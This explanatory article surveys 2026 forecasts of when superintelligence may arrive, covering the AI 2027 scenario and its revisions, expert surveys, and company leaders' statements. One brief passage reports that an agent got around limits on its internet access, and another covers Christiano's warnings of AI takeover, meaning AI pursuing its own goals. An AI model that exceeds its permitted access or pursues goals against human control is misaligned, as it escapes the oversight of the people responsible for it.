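The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence also allows ratios, but it has a maximum. If a person scored 1% of that maximum, no AI could be more than 100 times as intelligent as that person. Nobody can calculate the person's score, so nobody knows how far beyond human intelligence AI could go on this measure. Genewein and colleagues say that designing a practical test of general superhuman intelligence is an unsolved problem. AIs could compete against each other, as chess programs do, but the results would show only which one was better at the contest, not how many times more intelligent it was.

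A factor of 1,000 makes sense for narrower claims, such as those about speed or accuracy. An AI that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. If doctors misread one X-ray in 100, an AI that made a thousandth as many mistakes would misread one in 100,000. A hospital could test either claim, but it couldn't test whether the AI was 1,000 times smarter than its doctors.

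## When experts expect superintelligence, and why they disagree

People can forecast when AI will reach a particular milestone, such as doing all of a laboratory's research, though nobody can measure how many times smarter than a human an AI is. In late 2026, published forecasts for milestones at or near superintelligence ranged from early 2027 to mid-century and beyond. The dates vary partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

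### How to read a forecast

Forecasts can differ by years depending on the milestone. In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus collectively expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, while about 1,900 expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The easier milestone requires good results on a handful of tests, including a college-entrance exam in mathematics and an old video game. The harder one also requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

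One person's forecast can also vary with the milestone. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that, which would put the second milestone around 2044.

The probability attached to a date matters just as much. Alexander gives his first milestone a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045. A newspaper could truthfully report that he thinks such an AI could arrive by 2027, or that it might not arrive until after 2045.

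Many forecasts also depend on a condition, usually that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of ASI by 2030 at 60% if companies develop AI as fast as they can, but at only 10% if governments intervene. If the chance of government intervention is 30%, the overall forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%.

### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The best-known forecast of early superintelligence is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published in April 2025. In it, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, and AI passes human level around the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Some of its writers expected slower progress, including Eli Lifland, whose median estimate for an AI that could replace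 the best programmers was 2030.

The group then moved its dates later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying a Guardian article, gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave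 a 10% chance that the milestone would be reached by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

The method they preferred in August starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them u times as fast, the extra speed is u − 1, and the simplest version of the method assumes that this extra speed doubles at a steady rate. The time left until the milestone is then

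T = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where d is the doubling time and U is the speed-up at which a company no longer needs human programmers. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the current speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 in April, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. With a speed-up of 1.2, close to the higher estimate from METR's second trial, the date would be about May 2029.

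METR's November report then led the group to estimate that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, progress in a reconstruction of the AI 2027 scenario doesn't reach that speed until about April 2027, which would put the real world about five months ahead.

Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In their previous forecast, from August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, thought a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 was only as likely as not.

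They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Median date |
|---|---|
| Growth model, using only runs that match METR's findings for November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research judgement continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Each point on the Epoch index keeps adding more research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| The share of work that Anthropic automates keeps growing | Late 2027 |
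| Staff's own estimates of their productivity keep growing | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least reliable. To get it, the group ran its growth model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI had already made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August the group had forecast that such a speed-up was very unlikely, so the remaining runs are unusual. If the model was wrong about 2026, it could easily be wrong about 2027 too. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why it had failed but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

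These methods are also not independent, because most of them rely on figures from Anthropic. If the company's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He criticises forecasters who changed their minds because of METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about their own progress for months. The criticism is fair, but METR's report was still useful because the companies have an interest in appearing close to a breakthrough.

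### Christiano and Turner on the next 18 months

Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, gives an even more urgent warning. In three lectures in Toronto in November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and control events on Earth as humans do now. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September but was speaking for himself.

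Superintelligence could arrive without a takeover, because it might stay under human control. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, so even he thinks it probably won't happen that soon.

One of his main reasons is AI's progress in mathematics. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He also cited AI's rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index over the past year. In two months he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, though he said the data behind it gave him little confidence.

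He argues that machine learning resembles mathematics in some ways and gets far more money and attention. But he accepts that it is "messier" and needs more compute, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). His argument is weakest here, because a computer can check a finished proof in minutes or hours, while a new training method may need weeks on thousands of chips. The freelance scores also rose partly because the test changed.

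Christiano says any number for the risk is a subjective opinion. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. In November he said building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover something like a coin flip. The estimates are based on different conditions, so they don't show exactly how much his opinion changed, but he was clearly much more worried in November.

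Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told the NDTV World Summit that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. He thinks AI is already superintelligent at mathematics in many ways, but says its abilities are "spiky" and that it can still lack common sense. He thinks the skills that matter most for safety are persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity. He said only that superintelligence "could" arrive that soon, so he may still think it unlikely.

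Other people have moved in the same direction because of these warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who had been saying that AI might become smarter than people within ten years, said it was "terrifying" to hear Christiano talk about 18 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Olle Häggström writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's interview gave him another reason to shorten his own forecast. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both cited METR's work at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had studied a different company.

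### Company leaders and the years around 2030

Company leaders mostly forecast that AI will automate research within a few years. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of an AI building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Companies may set ambitious targets to attract staff and investors, so this date may not be a forecast of when OpenAI expects to succeed.

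Google's leaders have described AI speeding up its own development without giving a date for superintelligence. Co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases and that he expected further acceleration over the next year (The Random Archivist, in *2027*).

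Anthropic's earlier prediction, AGI by early 2027, can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that it would prove clearly wrong by mid-2027. The article expected more modest progress by early 2027, with AI making research engineering about twice as fast and usually succeeding at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day.

Patel expects AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. He expects superintelligence this soon even though he agrees with one of the sceptics' main arguments, that today's models have a serious weakness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

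Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the paper on explosive economic growth, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. But he sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at over 50%. When they discussed their forecasts with Patel (2026) in late November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they agreed that this difference wasn't huge. A government that took either estimate seriously would have to prepare for superintelligence now.

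### Later dates and doubts about the method

Large groups of experts have given much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%.

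AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the date for a 50% chance is 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap shows how much the wording of a question affects the answer, even among specialists. Both forecasts are conditional on science continuing without serious disruption.

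Yann LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy in September 2026. He has long argued that an AI needs an internal model of the physical world to predict the results of its actions, and that it can't get one from text alone. If he is right, more chips and more data won't be enough. But we can't infer a date from his argument, because researchers could find a better method next year, perhaps with the help of today's AI.

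Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has put AGI about a decade away, partly because agents don't keep learning from experience. He also argues that raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as raising it from 99% to 99.9%. An impressive demonstration may therefore come years before a system that people can trust, as it did with self-driving cars.

Gary Marcus called AI 2027 "a work of fiction", according to Antena 3. In September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and he remained doubtful after the Riemann proof in November, which he compared to Deep Blue's victory at chess.

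The other late forecasts are older than METR's report and the proof. LeCun's statement and the Metaculus dates are from the summer or September, and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is from the spring. These forecasters may have changed their minds since, so part of the gap between early and late dates may be due to the age of the forecasts.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI 2027 contained enough numbers for its writers to grade it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. A grade of 1 means that it was on schedule, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall grade was about 0.65, which they later raised to 0.75. Three of the predictions show how mixed the results were:

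| Measure | AI 2027 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The grading depended partly on which version of the forecast was used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace the forecasters had meant to predict, but at only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. The scenario also had China bringing its AI companies together into one national project in mid-2026, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says doesn't seem to have happened.

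An average grade can also hide a failure on the measure that matters most. Second Thoughts found that AI's effect on the speed of AI research had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. It objects that the overall grade mostly reflects other things, such as benchmarks and data centres. One of the scenario's writers replied that company revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

If the estimate based on METR's report is right, then in less than a year the speed-up went from one of the measures furthest behind the scenario to five months ahead of it. AI may have become that much more useful, or the estimates may be too uncertain to judge forecasts by. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also lowered their estimate of how useful AI was in early 2025, which made the speed-up look further behind the scenario.

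Expert panels have often underestimated AI. Forecasters surveyed about 2025 predicted about half the revenue the leading AI companies earned that year. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The Riemann proof also surprised the top forecasters. Between 2022 and 2023, the date in the AI Impacts survey moved from 2060 to 2047.

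But forecasters sometimes guess too high. The survey about 2025 predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, and the actual score was 81%. Slower progress that year led some people to choose later dates. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) roughly halved its estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated within three years. A year later, many forecasters were moving their dates earlier. These reversals are a reason to distrust any exact date, including the new ones for 2027.

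### Why the dates differ so much

Differing definitions explain less of the gap than they seem to. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project's stronger milestone requires AI to beat the best experts at virtually all tasks. That is harder in most respects, yet the project's forecasters give it a 35% to 65% chance of happening before 2028, while the median expert on the institute's panel expects AGI around 2050. The institute's panel must also agree that AGI exists, and its definition allows no exceptions among those occupations, but neither condition seems likely to account for a two-decade difference.

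Much of the disagreement is about which tasks reliably measure AI ability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is a third to half as long as on METR's. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks could then have a horizon of 320 hours, or eight working weeks, on the easily checked tasks, but only five to eight hours on ordinary work. Naam, who uses a different method and an 80% success rate, estimates a far larger gap between benchmarks and ordinary work.

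The more someone thinks AI research consists of easily checked tasks, rather than vague problems and slow experiments, the faster they should therefore expect it to be automated. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement. But these results also come from tasks whose answers people can check, so they don't settle the disagreement.

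Forecasters also disagree about how strongly better AI will speed up the next round of research. Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his understanding and says the process "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". He expects a worldwide shortage of compute around 2028, which might slow AI down just as it starts doing most of the research. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect training compute and research staff to grow more slowly. But Christiano sees no evidence that progress will slow within the next four years.

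These assumptions also affect the time between automating AI research and reaching superintelligence. In August the AI Futures Project updated its calculations to include the time needed to train each new model, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. Halstead also allowed for delays that the forecasting model might not include, by requiring at least six months between the automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts in a quarter of his simulations.

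### Pauses and pacing in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed down a little. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and Anthropic said that month it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of progress. Sam Altman agreed. Later that month, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By early December, Amodei had published a second essay with a plan for legislation, and OpenAI had proposed tracking progress by how well its models predict text, according to thezvi. President Trump has said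 that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

Pauses of a few weeks hardly change a forecast for 2030, but an international agreement to limit training could delay ASI by years. This matters for interpreting the early forecasts, which describe what would happen without a slowdown. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both want companies to slow down, and they publish their forecasts partly to persuade people to do so. If they succeed and ASI doesn't arrive in 2027, their forecasts won't have been wrong. A Metaculus date could be wrong in that case, because its forecasters have to allow for the chance that governments or companies will intervene.

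### What would change forecasters' minds

The early forecasts can soon be tested. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so he should choose a later date if the year ends without even a superhuman AI researcher and nobody has slowed development. A second METR assessment in mid-2027 could provide evidence sooner. If it showed that Anthropic was improving its models only 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025, that would remove the main reason for his group's change of mind. A figure of 3 or 4 times would make a date in the 2040s much harder to defend.

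The sceptics would need different evidence to change their minds. Karpathy should expect AGI earlier if an agent could spend six months in a job and improve as a good employee does. LeCun would have to reconsider if a system built mainly on a language model learned to handle unfamiliar physical situations as well as a person. Another perfect score on a programming test shouldn't change either man's view much, because neither doubts that AI can do well on such tests.

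Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI did both by the spring, he would have a reason to bring his dates forward, but evidence that research was speeding itself up would matter more, because these skills could improve without that happening. To raise his probability of an explosion before 2029 from 20% to 50%, he would need evidence that is four times as likely if one is coming as if it isn't. A model that designed and trained a clearly better successor, with people only watching, might well be enough.
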